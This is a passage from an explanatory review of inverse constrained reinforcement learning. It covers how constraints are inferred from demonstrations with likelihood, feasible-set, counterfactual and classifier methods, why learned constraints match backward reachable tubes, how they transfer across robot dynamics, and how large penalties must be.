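Scobee and Sastry answer this question with a likelihood. In their model, a noisy expert without constraints takes a route $\xi$ with probability $e^{R(\xi)}/Z$, where $R(\xi)$ is the route's total reward and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A constraint $C$ removes some routes and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. If the removed routes had a total probability of $q$, the probability of every remaining route is divided by $1-q$. For $N$ demonstrations $\mathcal D$ that all respect the constraint, this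 gives

$$P(\mathcal D\mid C)=\frac{P(\mathcal D)}{(1-q)^N}.$$

If any demonstration breaks a proposed constraint, the likelihood of the demonstrations under that constraint is zero. The best single constraint is therefore the one that rules out behavior with the greatest total probability without ruling out any demonstration. The likelihood formula is exact only when each action has a deterministic outcome.

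Suppose a rather erratic walker without constraints would choose among four routes with the probabilities below, and all ten demonstrations follow the path.

| Route | Probability without constraints | Forbidding it multiplies the likelihood by |
|---|---|---|
| Across the middle of the lawn | 0.50 | 1,024 |
| Across the corner of the lawn | 0.30 | 35 |
| Along the path | 0.15 | (would rule out the demonstrations) |
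| Past the bench | 0.05 | 1.7 |

The first factor is $2^{10}$, because removing half of the probability doubles the chance of each demonstration. The last is $(1/0.95)^{10}$. The walker would rarely have gone past the bench anyway, so ten walks that don't pass it are only weak evidence that going there is forbidden.

The first two routes both cross grass, so forbidding grass removes 0.8 of the probability and multiplies the likelihood by $5^{10}$, or almost ten million. Forbidding either route alone would increase the likelihood less. Each candidate constraint in this method forbids a single state, action or feature of the environment, so the same calculation can compare a forbidden place with a forbidden kind of move.

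Adding a constraint that no demonstration breaks never lowers the likelihood, so forbidding everything the expert did not do always maximizes it. Scobee and Sastry consider three remedies. One is to choose from a library of plausible constraints, and another is to subtract a penalty for size, but the number of combinations to compare grows exponentially. They choose the third, adding one constraint at a time, always the one that removes the most remaining probability, and stopping early. This greedy search may miss the best combination, but they prove that two greedy choices remove at least 75% of the probability that the best two could remove. For any number of choices, the guarantee stays above 63%.

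### When to stop

The search stops when the next constraint would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. The measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the routes in the data and the routes the model predicts, which is zero when the two match exactly. As in MOCI, removing a share $q$ of the remaining probability improves the fit by $-\ln(1-q)$. Scobee and Sastry use a threshold of 0.1 in their main results, so their search forbids any unvisited place that the model would enter more than about 9.5% of the time.

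In the example, that is enough for the algorithm to forbid the bench, even though the route past it is worse than the path. Once grass is off limits, the model predicts that the walker will take the path 75% of the time and pass the bench 25% of the time, so forbidding the bench lowers the divergence by 0.29. After ten walks, forbidding it is at least arguable, since a walker free to pass the bench would have a 6% chance of avoiding it every time.

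But the improvement is also 0.29 after a single walk along the path, when the same probability is 75%. Scobee and Sastry chose a rule that depends on the proportions in the data, not the number of demonstrations, because the probability of a whole dataset shrinks as the dataset grows. As a result, small datasets produce false constraints. In their grid experiments, the share of false constraints was higher with fewer demonstrations and with lower thresholds. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model could fit the data almost perfectly even though many of its constraints were false.

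Their test with people shows that no threshold avoids every error. Sixteen volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor that the researchers had divided into cells one foot wide. The algorithm found the obstacle but missed some of its cells, because the cells it had already forbidden made visits to those unlikely. It also forbade three cells that were free. A lower threshold might have found the missing cells, but it could also have forbidden more free ones.

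Penalizing the size of the constraint has not worked much better. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues includes four grids of 49 cells with known constraints. Most of the methods they tested learned to behave much like the expert, but in most settings they forbade more cells than the true constraint did. They could still imitate the expert well because forbidding a useless cell doesn't change the best route. Two of these methods penalized the size of the constraint during training, and the researchers conclude that this had limited impact.

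### What a wrong reward does

This inference depends on the learner having the right reward, because the reward determines which routes count as better. Suppose there is no rule about the lawn, but the walker likes the trees along the path, and this multiplies the odds of taking it by 20. The walker now takes the path 78% of the time, and ten times in a row with a probability of 8%. A learner whose reward omits the trees still gives the path a probability of only 15%. Forbidding grass therefore multiplies the likelihood of those ten trips by ten million, as before, and the learner wrongly concludes with high confidence that grass is forbidden.

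More data can correct this mistake, because a single walk across the grass shows that crossing isn't forbidden. This walker crosses on about one walk in five, so the correction would come soon. If the trees multiply the odds by 20,000 instead, the walker crosses on about one walk in 4,000. A thousand walks would then probably include no crossing, and each walk without one would make the false constraint look more certain.

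### Keeping every cost that fits

A learner can also keep the whole set of costs that fit, instead of choosing one. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call this the feasible cost set. They describe it using the advantage $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, which is the reward gained by taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then following the expert, compared with following the expert throughout. A cost function belongs to the set if it meets a condition for each kind of action:

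- An action the expert takes has the same expected total cost as the expert's policy.
- An action the expert never takes, and whose advantage is positive, has a higher expected cost than the expert's policy.
- An action the expert never takes, and whose advantage is zero or negative, does not have a higher expected cost.

The result assumes that the constraint is strict, or that it is soft and the expert never randomizes.

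These conditions match the three classes above, but the last one isn't fully supported by the evidence. A cost function that also forbids the bench would explain the expert's behavior equally well, but the definition excludes it because the set contains only costs that forbid as few actions as possible. For a strict constraint, every cost function in the set therefore forbids the same actions, and they differ only in how large the costs are. On the lawn, the cost of stepping onto the grass can be any positive number up to the allowed maximum, while the cost of going to the bench is always zero. The set therefore doesn't represent uncertainty about which useless places are forbidden.

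A route that earns as much as the expert's but that the expert never takes is a borderline case. Yue and colleagues treat it as a violation in their informal explanation, but their formal result puts such actions in the harmless class. The formal treatment is safer, since an expert with two equally good routes may take the same one out of habit.

### What exploration adds

A learner usually has to estimate both the dynamics and the expert's policy. Yue and colleagues let it explore the environment and see which action the expert would take in every state it reaches. This is much more informative than a recording of the expert, because it shows what the expert would do in states the expert never visits.

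For example, suppose the short route from the gate to the door crosses the grass and then a flower bed, and takes 3 steps, while the path takes 5. Recordings cannot show whether stepping onto the grass or into the flower bed breaks the rule. If the expert instead starts on the grass and only the grass is forbidden, the rule is already broken and the expert continues through the flowers. If only the flower bed is forbidden, the expert turns back to the gate and takes the path. The learner then infers that the flower bed is forbidden, because crossing it would have saved 4 steps. Avoiding the grass needs no further explanation, because stepping onto it from the gate and turning back would bring the total to 7 steps. But the expert also turns back if both are forbidden, in which case the learner misses the rule about grass.

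The learner's first strategy, BEAR, replaces the reward with a bound on the current error in the cost and explores wherever that bound is large. The number of samples it needs grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs, and halving the tolerated error takes about four times as many. It also needs about four times as many if the smallest advantage separating an untaken action from the expert's choice is half as large, because a small error in the estimates could then put that action in the wrong class.

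The second strategy, PCSE, saves samples by exploring only with policies that could still be optimal. These policies must have an estimated cost within the budget plus a margin and an estimated reward close to the best. In four simulated grids where 5% of moves were random, PCSE needed the fewest samples of six strategies, though all six performed about equally well in the end.

In two of the four grids, the learned constraints never fully matched the true ones. Yue and colleagues explain that the missing constraints did not affect the expert's behavior. Exploration brings the estimated set closer to the exact feasible set, but it cannot remove the ambiguity within that set or recover what the definition leaves out. Exploration can also be dangerous, because BEAR sends the learner where its estimates are least certain, which may well be in a forbidden region.

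### Simulating the routes the expert declined

Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), a method by Zhang and colleagues, avoids this danger because it tests alternatives only in its learned model. It is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which hold at the optimum of a constrained problem. The method treats an unvisited state as possibly forbidden only if the state lies on a simulated route that outperforms the expert's.

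The method takes 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration and produces 64 variations by adding random noise to the actions. It runs the original and altered actions through the same model from the same starting state. Each score includes an estimate of the reward still to come after the last step, so that a variation can't score higher just by gaining reward quickly and ending in a bad state. Variations that score higher than the original count as evidence of a violation.

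Zhang and colleagues prove that such a variation must break the constraint at some step if the expert is globally optimal and both the model and the estimate of future reward are exact. The proof doesn't show which step breaks it. During training, the method raises the average cost over all 24 steps of the variation.

They compared the selected variations with the true constraints in five simulated robot tasks. Between 92% and 100% of the variations contained a violation, so the basic inference worked well even with a learned model. Of the states in these variations, between 75% and 100% were violations, so in the worst case a quarter of the states that the method pushed toward "forbidden" were allowed. Early states are the most likely to be allowed. In a task where a half cheetah must not run too far back, none of the selected variations broke the rule at the first step, but 83% did at the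 last.

These simulated violations are not enough to learn a useful constraint. Trained on them alone, the network rejected every state in the test data for all five tasks. When the demonstrated states were also labeled as safe, it still rejected nearly everything else. The full method also requires the demonstrations to satisfy a simplified version of the KKT conditions. Roughly, if a small change at a demonstrated point would increase the reward, a constraint must be blocking that change, because otherwise the expert should already have made it. The next table shows what share of a separate set of recorded transitions each version allows.

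| Task and constrained quantity | Truly allowed | Simulated violations and safe demonstrations | KKT conditions alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 77% | 2% | 99% | 68% |
| Ant, joint speeds | 63% | 15% | 89% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 45% | 9% | 59% | 24% |
| Half cheetah, position | 51% | 1% | 39% | 36% |
| Walker, forward speed | 26% | 4% | 69% | 20% |

The KKT conditions alone allow too much on four of the five tasks, probably because they apply only at demonstrated points and so barely restrict other states. The full method is much more accurate overall, but it is still too strict on every task, so it reduces the problem of forbidding harmless states without eliminating it.

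Zhang and colleagues mainly compared CF-KKT with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recorded data. To learn the constraint in each task, both methods used 50,000 transitions from experts, and only ICSDICE used another 200,000 from policies that might break the constraint. Policies trained with CF-KKT's learned constraints broke the true constraint between 35% and 97% less often than with ICSDICE's. Violations fell from about 88 to 3 steps per thousand for the ant with a speed limit, but only from 83 to 54 for the half cheetah.

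In four simulated mazes, the researchers measured the overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas by dividing the shared area by the combined area. The overlap averaged 0.71 for CF-KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE. This test measures the shape of the forbidden area better than its size, because for every method the researchers marked the 15% of positions with the highest learned cost as forbidden. When a planner used CF-KKT's maps, 4% to 9% of its steps were in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% with ICSDICE's.

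The method depends on the reward as much as the likelihood method does. When the researchers replaced the known reward with a network trained to predict it, violations rose on all five tasks, from 54 to 134 steps per thousand for the half cheetah. Training the network to match the true reward's slope as well as its value reduced the half cheetah's violations to 51. The improvement was smaller on some other tasks, and this training requires the true slope, which a learner that doesn't know the reward would not have.

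### Treating unfamiliar states as suspect

Some methods do not distinguish forbidden states from useless ones. One example is SafeQIL, presented by Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) in *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*. It trains a classifier to estimate the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state comes from the demonstrations, rather than inferring a constraint. It treats unfamiliar states as potentially unsafe even if no better route passes through them.

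The classifier changes how the learner values its actions. The learner receives the ordinary task reward in familiar states, but in unfamiliar ones it mostly receives a penalty of $\ln\phi(s)$ instead, which is $-0.7$ when $\phi$ is one half and $-4.6$ when $\phi$ is 1%. SafeQIL also discourages action values in unfamiliar states from exceeding a limit taken from the most similar demonstrated state, so a large reward in an unknown place can't easily draw the learner there. The learner can still pass through unfamiliar states, but the penalties encourage it to return to familiar ones.

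SafeQIL would penalize both the grass and the bench on the errand to the door. The penalty on the bench does no harm in this case, because the walker has no reason to go there. The method becomes too cautious when the demonstrations miss useful places that are allowed, and Papadopoulos and Vouros list this dependence on coverage as a limitation. They add that the method can be too permissive where coverage is poor, since the classifier may misjudge states unlike any it was trained on.

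They tested SafeQIL on four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulations in which a small robot has to reach goals, press buttons, push objects or move in a circle without breaking safety rules. People used a keyboard to record 40 demonstrations of each task without breaking any of these rules. They compared SafeQIL with other methods, including VICRL, which Liu and colleagues introduced with their benchmark and which learns a probability distribution over constraints. The results are averages over three training runs.

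| Task | Cost without constraints | SafeQIL cost | VICRL cost | SafeQIL reward | VICRL reward | Human reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals | 49 | 34 | 63 | 5.3 | 21.9 | 11.4 |
| Moving in a circle | 392 | 29 | 5 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 24.3 |
| Pressing buttons | 299 | 70 | 35 | −3.8 | −14.1 | 14.1 |
| Pushing an object | 245 | 57 | 56 | −0.6 | −9.1 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 93% compared with soft actor-critic, the unconstrained algorithm it builds on. Papadopoulos and Vouros emphasize that it offers a steadier compromise between cost and reward than VICRL, which earned less reward than SafeQIL when pressing buttons and pushing an object. But VICRL had a lower cost on three of the four tasks, and when moving in a circle it earned nearly the same reward with a fifth of the cost. The differences are also uncertain, because SafeQIL's cost for pressing buttons varied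 so much between runs that its standard deviation, 73, was larger than its average.

An ablation on the goal task gives only weak support for the limit on values. Without the limit, the average cost fell from 34 to 29 and the reward from 5.3 to 4.3, but both varied much more between runs. The limit seems to make training more consistent, though three runs are too few to be sure.

The human demonstrators earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks and never broke a rule, so it was possible to do better while staying in the kinds of states they had shown. SafeQIL's remaining violations therefore can't have been necessary to finish the task, and on the button and pushing tasks it broke the rules often and still earned negative reward.

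## Whether a learned constraint survives a change of dynamics

An expert may stay out of a place that is neither forbidden nor useless, because once there it could no longer avoid breaking the rule. For example, if a driver heads for a wall at 10 m/s, a crash becomes unavoidable well before the car reaches the wall. The car needs 10 m to stop if its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second, and 20 m if they slow it by only 2.5 m/s every second.

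Control engineers separate two sets of states here. The failure set contains the states in which the constraint has already been broken, which for the car means contact with the wall. The backward reachable tube contains the states from which a given system can no longer be sure of avoiding the failure set. With distance $d$ to the wall, speed $v$ and maximum braking $a$, the car is in the tube when

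$$d<\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The wall is in the same place for both cars, but the tube, the set of states from which a car can no longer avoid hitting the wall, depends on the brakes. Careful drivers never enter the tube, so an observer sees the distance they keep, not where the wall is. A learner can rely on that distance if it drives the same car, but the distance may be wrong for a car with different brakes.

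### Why the demonstrations don't show the wall

Mohamad Qadri, Gokul Swamy and colleagues studied this problem in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025). Their Lemma 4.1 states that an expert who must avoid the failure set $\mathcal F$ has the same optimal policies as one who must avoid the whole backward reachable tube.

The tube includes the failure set, so a policy that avoids the tube also avoids the failure set. Conversely, a policy that enters the tube ends up in the failure set, so a policy that avoids the failure set never enters the tube. The two rules therefore allow the same policies, and for any given reward, the same policy is best under both. So demonstrations of further tasks can't separate the two rules either, as long as the dynamics stay the same.

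The argument also works for any set $C$ between the two:

$$\mathcal F\subseteq C\subseteq \mathrm{BRT}(\mathcal F),$$

where $\mathrm{BRT}(\mathcal F)$ is the tube. Suppose a new law forbids driving at 10 m/s or more within 5 m of a wall. Drivers whose cars need 10 m to stop would not change their behavior at all, so nobody could tell from watching them whether the law exists.

The lemma holds only under two conditions. First, the task has to last long enough for the failure to happen. If the recording ends at a finish line 5 m before the wall, a driver can cross the line at full speed without breaking the rule before the recording ends. Second, the expert has to guard against the same disturbances that define the tube. Qadri and colleagues define it for the worst possible wind or friction. An expert who faces only ordinary wind can safely pass through states that the worst wind would make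 fatal, so the demonstrations can enter the tube.

### What an ideal classifier finds

The lemma doesn't specify which of the many fitting sets an algorithm returns. Theorem 4.2 does, for an idealized, single-task version of Kim and colleagues' multi-task method. The expert has entropy regularization, and the learner starts with no constraint. The algorithm trains the learner's policy once, then trains a classifier to tell the learner's states from the expert's.

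If $\rho_0(s)$ and $\rho_E(s)$ are the rates at which the learner and the expert visit state $s$, the best classifier is, up to an added constant,

$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_0(s)}{\rho_E(s)}.$$

A state has a value of 0.69 if the learner visits it twice as often as the expert, and an infinite value if the learner visits it and the expert never does. The theorem counts only states with infinite values as unsafe. By the lemma, the expert never visits the tube, so every state in the tube that the learner reaches has an infinite value. If the expert also visits every state outside the tube at least occasionally, those states all have finite values, and the inferred unsafe set is exactly the tube.

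The assumption about the expert's visits is strong. Entropy regularization helps, because it makes the expert try every action that doesn't break the constraint, but the expert still never enters a walled courtyard without a gate. In simulation, a learner with no constraint can walk through the wall into the courtyard. The classifier then marks the courtyard as unsafe, although standing in it breaks no rule.

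Human drivers and trained controllers visit far fewer states than this ideal expert, so the classifier also forbids many safe but unvisited states, like the bench in the lawn example.

### Why other methods can find the failure set

Theorem 4.2 describes a classifier that forbids everything the expert never visits, so it returns the largest forbidden set that fits the expert's behavior. A method that prefers small constraints can return something closer to the failure set, as in an earlier paper that combined reachable sets with constraint inference.

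Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, extended Scobee and Sastry's likelihood method to systems that move continuously. One was a pendulum whose state is its angle and angular velocity. They divided the possible states into 100 cells, made one cell off limits, and simulated experts who swung the pendulum from one state to another with little effort. To keep these experts safe, they computed the tube of the forbidden cell and had a safety controller take over at its edge. They point out that this takeover only rules out trajectories that could not have stayed safe, so it leaves the optimal trajectory unchanged. This is also the main idea of Lemma 4.1, which came four years later.

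However, Stocking and colleagues used the tube only to produce demonstrations. Their algorithm searched for the forbidden cell itself. With suitable settings, it ranked that cell among the five most likely of the 100 cells after nine demonstrations, even though it used a coarse model of the pendulum.

The likelihood method should tend to select the failure set, because it chooses the constraint that rules out the largest share of the behavior the model predicts. Every trajectory that enters the tube goes on to enter the failure set, so forbidding the failure set rules out at least as much as forbidding any other part of the tube. Once the failure set is forbidden, the model no longer predicts trajectories that enter the rest of the tube, so forbidding the rest as well rules out nothing more. This argument requires that the dynamics model be accurate and that the failure set be one of the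 candidate constraints. The demonstrations are equally consistent with forbidding the whole tube, so the result also depends on the method's bias toward small constraints.

### A test with two simulated cars

Qadri and colleagues tested their theory on a simplified car that moves in the direction it faces, at a nominal speed of 0.6. A disturbance can push it at up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile version can change its speed by up to 1.5 in either direction and turn at a rate of up to 1.5. For the less agile version, both limits are 0.7. The agile car can therefore back away from an obstacle at 0.9, while the other can reverse at only 0.1 and has to turn away in time.

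The obstacle was a circle of radius 1. For each car, the researchers trained expert policies that knew where the obstacle was, and collected about 150 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They then ran the multi-task algorithm on each set of demonstrations. Separately, they computed the two true tubes on a grid of eight million states. They counted a state as unsafe if the learned constraint exceeded 0.6 on a scale from -1 to 1. This criterion is much looser than the theorem's, which uses infinite values.

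In the plots, the learned sets resemble the tubes, and both are larger for the less agile car. The agile car's tube nearly matches the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest that researchers have often mistaken the learned set for the failure set because they usually test on agile systems, where the two nearly coincide.

The paper also presents classification scores as support for the theory, but according to the caption, they compare the learned set with the true failure set rather than the tube. If the caption is right, high scores would show that the learned set is close to the obstacle, not that it matches the tube. This distinction hardly matters for the agile car. For the less agile one, the main evidence that the algorithm found the tube is that the learned set looks like it. The learned sets also contain errors, which the researchers attribute to limited coverage. They capped the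 number of tasks because the algorithm has to train a full policy for each one.

### Moving the constraint to another car

Qadri and colleagues conclude from the shapes of the learned sets that a constraint learned on one car can't simply be used on the other. Their lemma makes it possible to check when doing so goes wrong.

Suppose a learner studies the car that brakes at 5 m/s² and then has to drive the one that brakes at 2.5 m/s². The learned constraint allows a speed of 10 m/s at 15 m from the wall, but the new car needs 20 m to stop from that speed and would hit the wall at 5 m/s even with full braking. Qadri and colleagues warn that when the learned set is too small, as it is here, the robot is likely to enter unsafe states while it explores.

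A planner that looks far enough ahead avoids the crash. At full braking from 15 m, the new car enters the learned set after 10 m, when it is 5 m from the wall and still moving at about 7 m/s. The planner predicts this violation and rejects the speed of 10 m/s at 15 m. The new car can stay out of the learned set only if $d\ge v^2/5$, which is exactly the new car's own safe distance. The transferred constraint is therefore dangerous for a learner that explores by trial and error or checks only its current state, but it doesn't change the best safe policy.

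If the learner instead studies the car with the weaker brakes and then drives the one with the stronger brakes, it keeps 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s, although 10 m would be enough. This is safe but adds a second to every stop, because the learner brakes gently for 4 seconds when it could have kept its speed for 1 second and then braked hard for 2.

Transferring the constraint from a moderately agile car to a less agile one doesn't cause the same problem. The learned set is larger than the failure set, but the less agile car couldn't have escaped failure from the extra states anyway. Suppose the demonstrators' car brakes at 4 m/s² and needs 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s, and the learner's car brakes at 2.5 m/s². The learned set forbids being 11 m from the wall at 10 m/s, which is not yet a failure, but the learner's car couldn't stop in time from there either.

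If one system can do everything another can, its tube lies inside the other's. A constraint learned exactly on the more agile system therefore lies between the failure set and the less agile system's tube, so by the lemma it leads to the same optimal policies on the less agile system as the failure set does. A learned constraint is too cautious only if it includes states from which the new system could still avoid failure. This can happen when the new system is more agile, or when neither system is more agile overall, for example if one car has better brakes and the other has better steering.

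The learned tube contains the failure set, whichever system the demonstrations came from. A policy that never enters the tube is therefore safe under any dynamics, although such a policy may be inefficient or may not exist. In this respect, an exact strict constraint survives a change of dynamics better than the paper's title suggests. Yue and colleagues likewise found in 2025 that transferring a constraint to a new environment protects safety better than transferring a reward correction.

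The argument holds only if the learned set contains the whole failure set, which real learned constraints may not. The method in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, for example, can prove states unsafe only within one step's movement of the unsafe region's boundary. A planner that avoids only this thin shell, and checks its route only at each time step, may be safe with the original system. If the new system moves twice as far per step, the planner may jump over the shell into the unsafe states behind it.

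### Turning the learned set into a safety filter

For some controllers, the tube is more useful than the failure set. A safety filter checks the action that another controller proposes and changes it if necessary. One common kind uses a control barrier function, a function $B$ that is zero or positive on a set of safe states. For every state $x$ there must be an action $u$ that satisfies

$$\dot B(x,u)+\alpha(B(x))\ge 0,$$

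where $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Far from the edge of the safe set, $B$ may fall quickly, but at the edge it may not fall at all. The filter chooses the action closest to the proposed one that meets this condition.

For a car that brakes at up to 5 m/s², a suitable function is $B=d-v^2/10$, the distance left over after an emergency stop. With $\alpha(B)=B$, the condition for braking at a rate $u$ becomes

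$$v\left(1-\frac u5\right)\le B.$$

At 10 m/s, the filter requires no braking 20 m from the wall, half braking at 15 m and full braking at 10 m. If the same filter is installed in the car with the weaker brakes, it still requires no braking at 20 m, even though this car already has to brake as hard as it can. The filter uses only information about the current moment, so it depends on a function that already accounts for how the system moves.

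The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes predictive safety filters, which plan a short trajectory for each proposed action instead of relying on a large safe set computed in advance. With such a filter, a learner that knows the wall's position can calculate the stopping distance of whatever car it is driving.

In October 2025, Yuxuan Yang and Hussein Sibai used the result on tubes to train barrier functions in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*. A barrier function needs to describe the largest set of states in which a controller can keep the system indefinitely. If a learned constraint marks exactly the tube, the remaining states form that set.

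Their method requires the system's dynamics, safe demonstrations and a reference controller that performs the task but ignores safety. It runs the reference controller with the current safety filter and trains a classifier to separate the resulting states from the expert's. It repeats these two steps until the classifier converges. The classifier then labels states from new simulated runs as safe or unsafe, and a neural network learns a barrier function from these labels.

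Yang and Sibai tested the method on a point robot passing a round obstacle, an inverted pendulum, a car with limited steering and a quadrotor that had to stay off the ground. They compared it with the same kind of network trained on correct labels:

| System | Collisions with learned labels | Collisions with correct labels | Successes with learned labels | Successes with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
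| Point robot | 0% | 0% | 81% | 86% |
| Pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 0.3% | 98% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17% | 1.5% | 77% | 98% |

The learned labels worked almost as well as the correct ones on the pendulum and the car, but not on the quadrotor. The gap on the quadrotor came partly from a shortcut that chose safe actions from a coarse grid during training. Without the shortcut, collisions fell to 9% and successes rose to 88%, still well short of the results with correct labels. Two earlier methods that learn barrier functions from demonstrations did worse overall, and one crashed the quadrotor in 75% of runs.

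The point robot can stop instantly, so its tube is just the obstacle. The classifier found the obstacle but also marked the area far from it as unsafe, because the demonstrations never went there. The results also depend heavily on the threshold for calling a state unsafe, which Yang and Sibai set between 0.3 and 0.6 for different systems. They suggest choosing it by testing several values. If those tests count collisions, someone has to define a collision first, but the method is meant for cases where the failure set is hard to specify.

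These experiments used the same dynamics for the demonstrations and the tests, so they are evidence that learned tubes can be useful on the original system. They don't show that a barrier function would work on a system with different dynamics, and the braking example suggests that it may not.

### Combining constraints from several systems

Qadri and colleagues propose recovering the failure set itself by collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. Every tube contains the failure set, so if the learned constraints are exact, their intersection contains it too. Adding another system cannot enlarge the intersection and may shrink it.

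How much smaller the intersection is depends on the systems. If each one can do everything the less agile ones can, the intersection is the tube of the most agile system. Once we have the car that needs 10 m to stop, we learn nothing more from the car that needs 20 m. We could show that being 1 m from the wall at 10 m/s is not itself a failure only if some demonstrator could brake at 50 m/s², about five times the acceleration of gravity. Systems with different strengths are more informative. A car with good brakes and a car with good steering can escape from different states, so their tubes may overlap in an area much smaller than either.

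By the lemma, the intersection is useful as long as it lies inside the new system's tube, even if it doesn't equal the failure set. With demonstrations from cars that brake at 2.5 and 5 m/s², the learned constraint doesn't unnecessarily restrict a new car that brakes at 3 m/s². But a car that brakes at 8 m/s² has to keep a distance of 10 m when traveling at 10 m/s, even though it can stop in 6.25 m.

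Errors in the learned constraints are a bigger problem for this proposal. If any one constraint misses part of the failure set, the intersection misses it too. If each of five constraints independently misses 5% of the failure set, their intersection misses about 23%. Intersecting is very good at removing false alarms, however. If each constraint independently forbids 20% of the safe states, the intersection forbids only 0.03% of them. Intersecting learned constraints therefore reduces excessive caution but increases the risk of violations, which is a poor trade if the failure is a crash.

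### Separating the constraint from the dynamics

Another option is to limit what the constraint can depend on, for example to the car's position but not its speed. A driver who rolls up slowly and parks 1 m from the wall then shows that this position is allowed at any speed. With enough such drivers, only the wall remains forbidden. Qadri and colleagues mention a similar idea, learning constraints from features that don't depend on the dynamics and that the new system can match. But the choice of features is an assumption about the rule, since a constraint on position alone can't express a speed limit outside a school.

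Knowing the system's dynamics can also help. The method in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* uses only alternative routes that the system could follow, and it lets the user choose which features the constraint depends on. Its tests included a point that can change direction instantly, a point with momentum and a car with limited steering. The best version recovered the obstacle exactly for the point that can change direction instantly and almost exactly for the car, even though the limited steering made better routes harder to find. Each test used a single system, so none measured transfer, but a correct map of obstacles would be valid for any vehicle.

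An observer who also knows how the other agent's safety filter works may be able to infer the constraint from a single moment. Suppose the car with the 5 m/s² brakes uses the filter described above and would otherwise keep its speed. If it brakes at half strength while moving at 10 m/s, then $B$ must be 5 m, so the wall is 15 m ahead. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (2026) uses this kind of structure to infer other agents' constraints while they are moving, without expert demonstrations. The method needs a model of the other agents and assumes that they use such filters.

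All of these approaches can infer the wrong constraint if the assumed dynamics are wrong. Suppose a learner assumes that drivers brake as late as possible, and it observes a car start to brake at 10 m/s with a wall 10 m ahead. If it assumes the brakes can slow the car at only 2.5 m/s², it will place the wall 20 m ahead and may later drive into the real one. If it assumes they can manage 10 m/s², it will place the wall 5 m ahead and be too cautious.

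Zhang and colleagues fit the dynamics to the demonstrations and analyze how errors in the fit affect the recovered constraint when the constraint's general formula is known. A fitted model would probably not make such a large error about the brakes, because the recordings show how quickly the car slows down. The model is less reliable for maneuvers that no expert performed, such as an emergency stop when every demonstrator braked gently.

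## What happens to a learned penalty when the task changes

If a learner explains the walk around the lawn with a penalty of 4 for crossing it, the learner will cross when doing so saves 20 steps, even if the lawn is forbidden. A penalty of the wrong size probably also explains why the IRL baseline in Lindner and colleagues' driving experiment broke more rules on its new task.

If the constraint has a positive budget, there may be no penalty of the right size (Proposition 2). If it is a strict prohibition, a penalty of 21 would keep the walker off the lawn on both errands. But the demonstrations give only a lower bound on the penalty, so someone who knows how much future tasks can reward a violation has to supply the larger number.

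### How large a fixed penalty must be

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, worked out a sufficient penalty for systems with deterministic dynamics. They assume that a system that can no longer avoid failure will fail within $T$ steps, as a car does when it is too close to a wall to stop. A finite threshold then exists, and with any penalty above it, every optimal policy is safe and also optimal for the constrained problem. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, their theorem implies that this penalty is always enough:

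$$p>\frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right].$$

The bracketed expression is an upper bound on what the agent can gain by giving up safety. Its first term is the most reward the agent can collect on the way to failure, and its second term covers the step on which the agent leaves the safe states. The factor in front compensates for discounting, which can shrink the penalty to as little as $\gamma^T$ of its size because it arrives up to $T$ steps later.

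| Longest time to failure | Sufficient penalty, $\gamma=0.99$ | Sufficient penalty, $\gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 10 steps | 13 | 23 |
| 20 steps | 24 | 82 |
| 50 steps | 68 | about 2,100 |

A short-sighted agent therefore needs a very large penalty if failures develop slowly. The same penalty works for every task with rewards in this range, but a task with rewards ten times as large needs a penalty ten times as large. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses a similar condition but applies the penalty at every step after the failure. With $\gamma=0.9$ and failures up to 20 steps away, the penalty has to be more than 7.2 per step.

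Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, cover environments with random outcomes, for failures that end the task. Let $D$ be the largest expected number of steps that any policy takes to finish, and let $C$ be the smallest difference that the choice of policy makes to the chance of finishing safely. A penalty above

$$(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

then makes every optimal policy as safe as the environment allows. Suppose stepping onto the grass ends the walk, rewards range from -1 to 0 per step, and the longest route takes 22 steps. If the walker has full control, a penalty just above 22 is enough. If the choice of route changes the chance of ending up on the grass by only 10 percentage points, the penalty has to exceed 220. The paper also states that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe for all rewards, which is too strong. A walker with a big enough reward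 waiting at the door would stay off such grass without any penalty.

### What a very large penalty costs

For a strict prohibition, Massiani and colleagues prove that all penalties above the threshold lead to the same optimal behavior, so in theory it does no harm to set the penalty at a million to cover future tasks. They warn that in practice an arbitrarily large penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. For example, a network that has to predict values near -1,000,000 next to the lawn will have trouble learning that one path is a step shorter than another.

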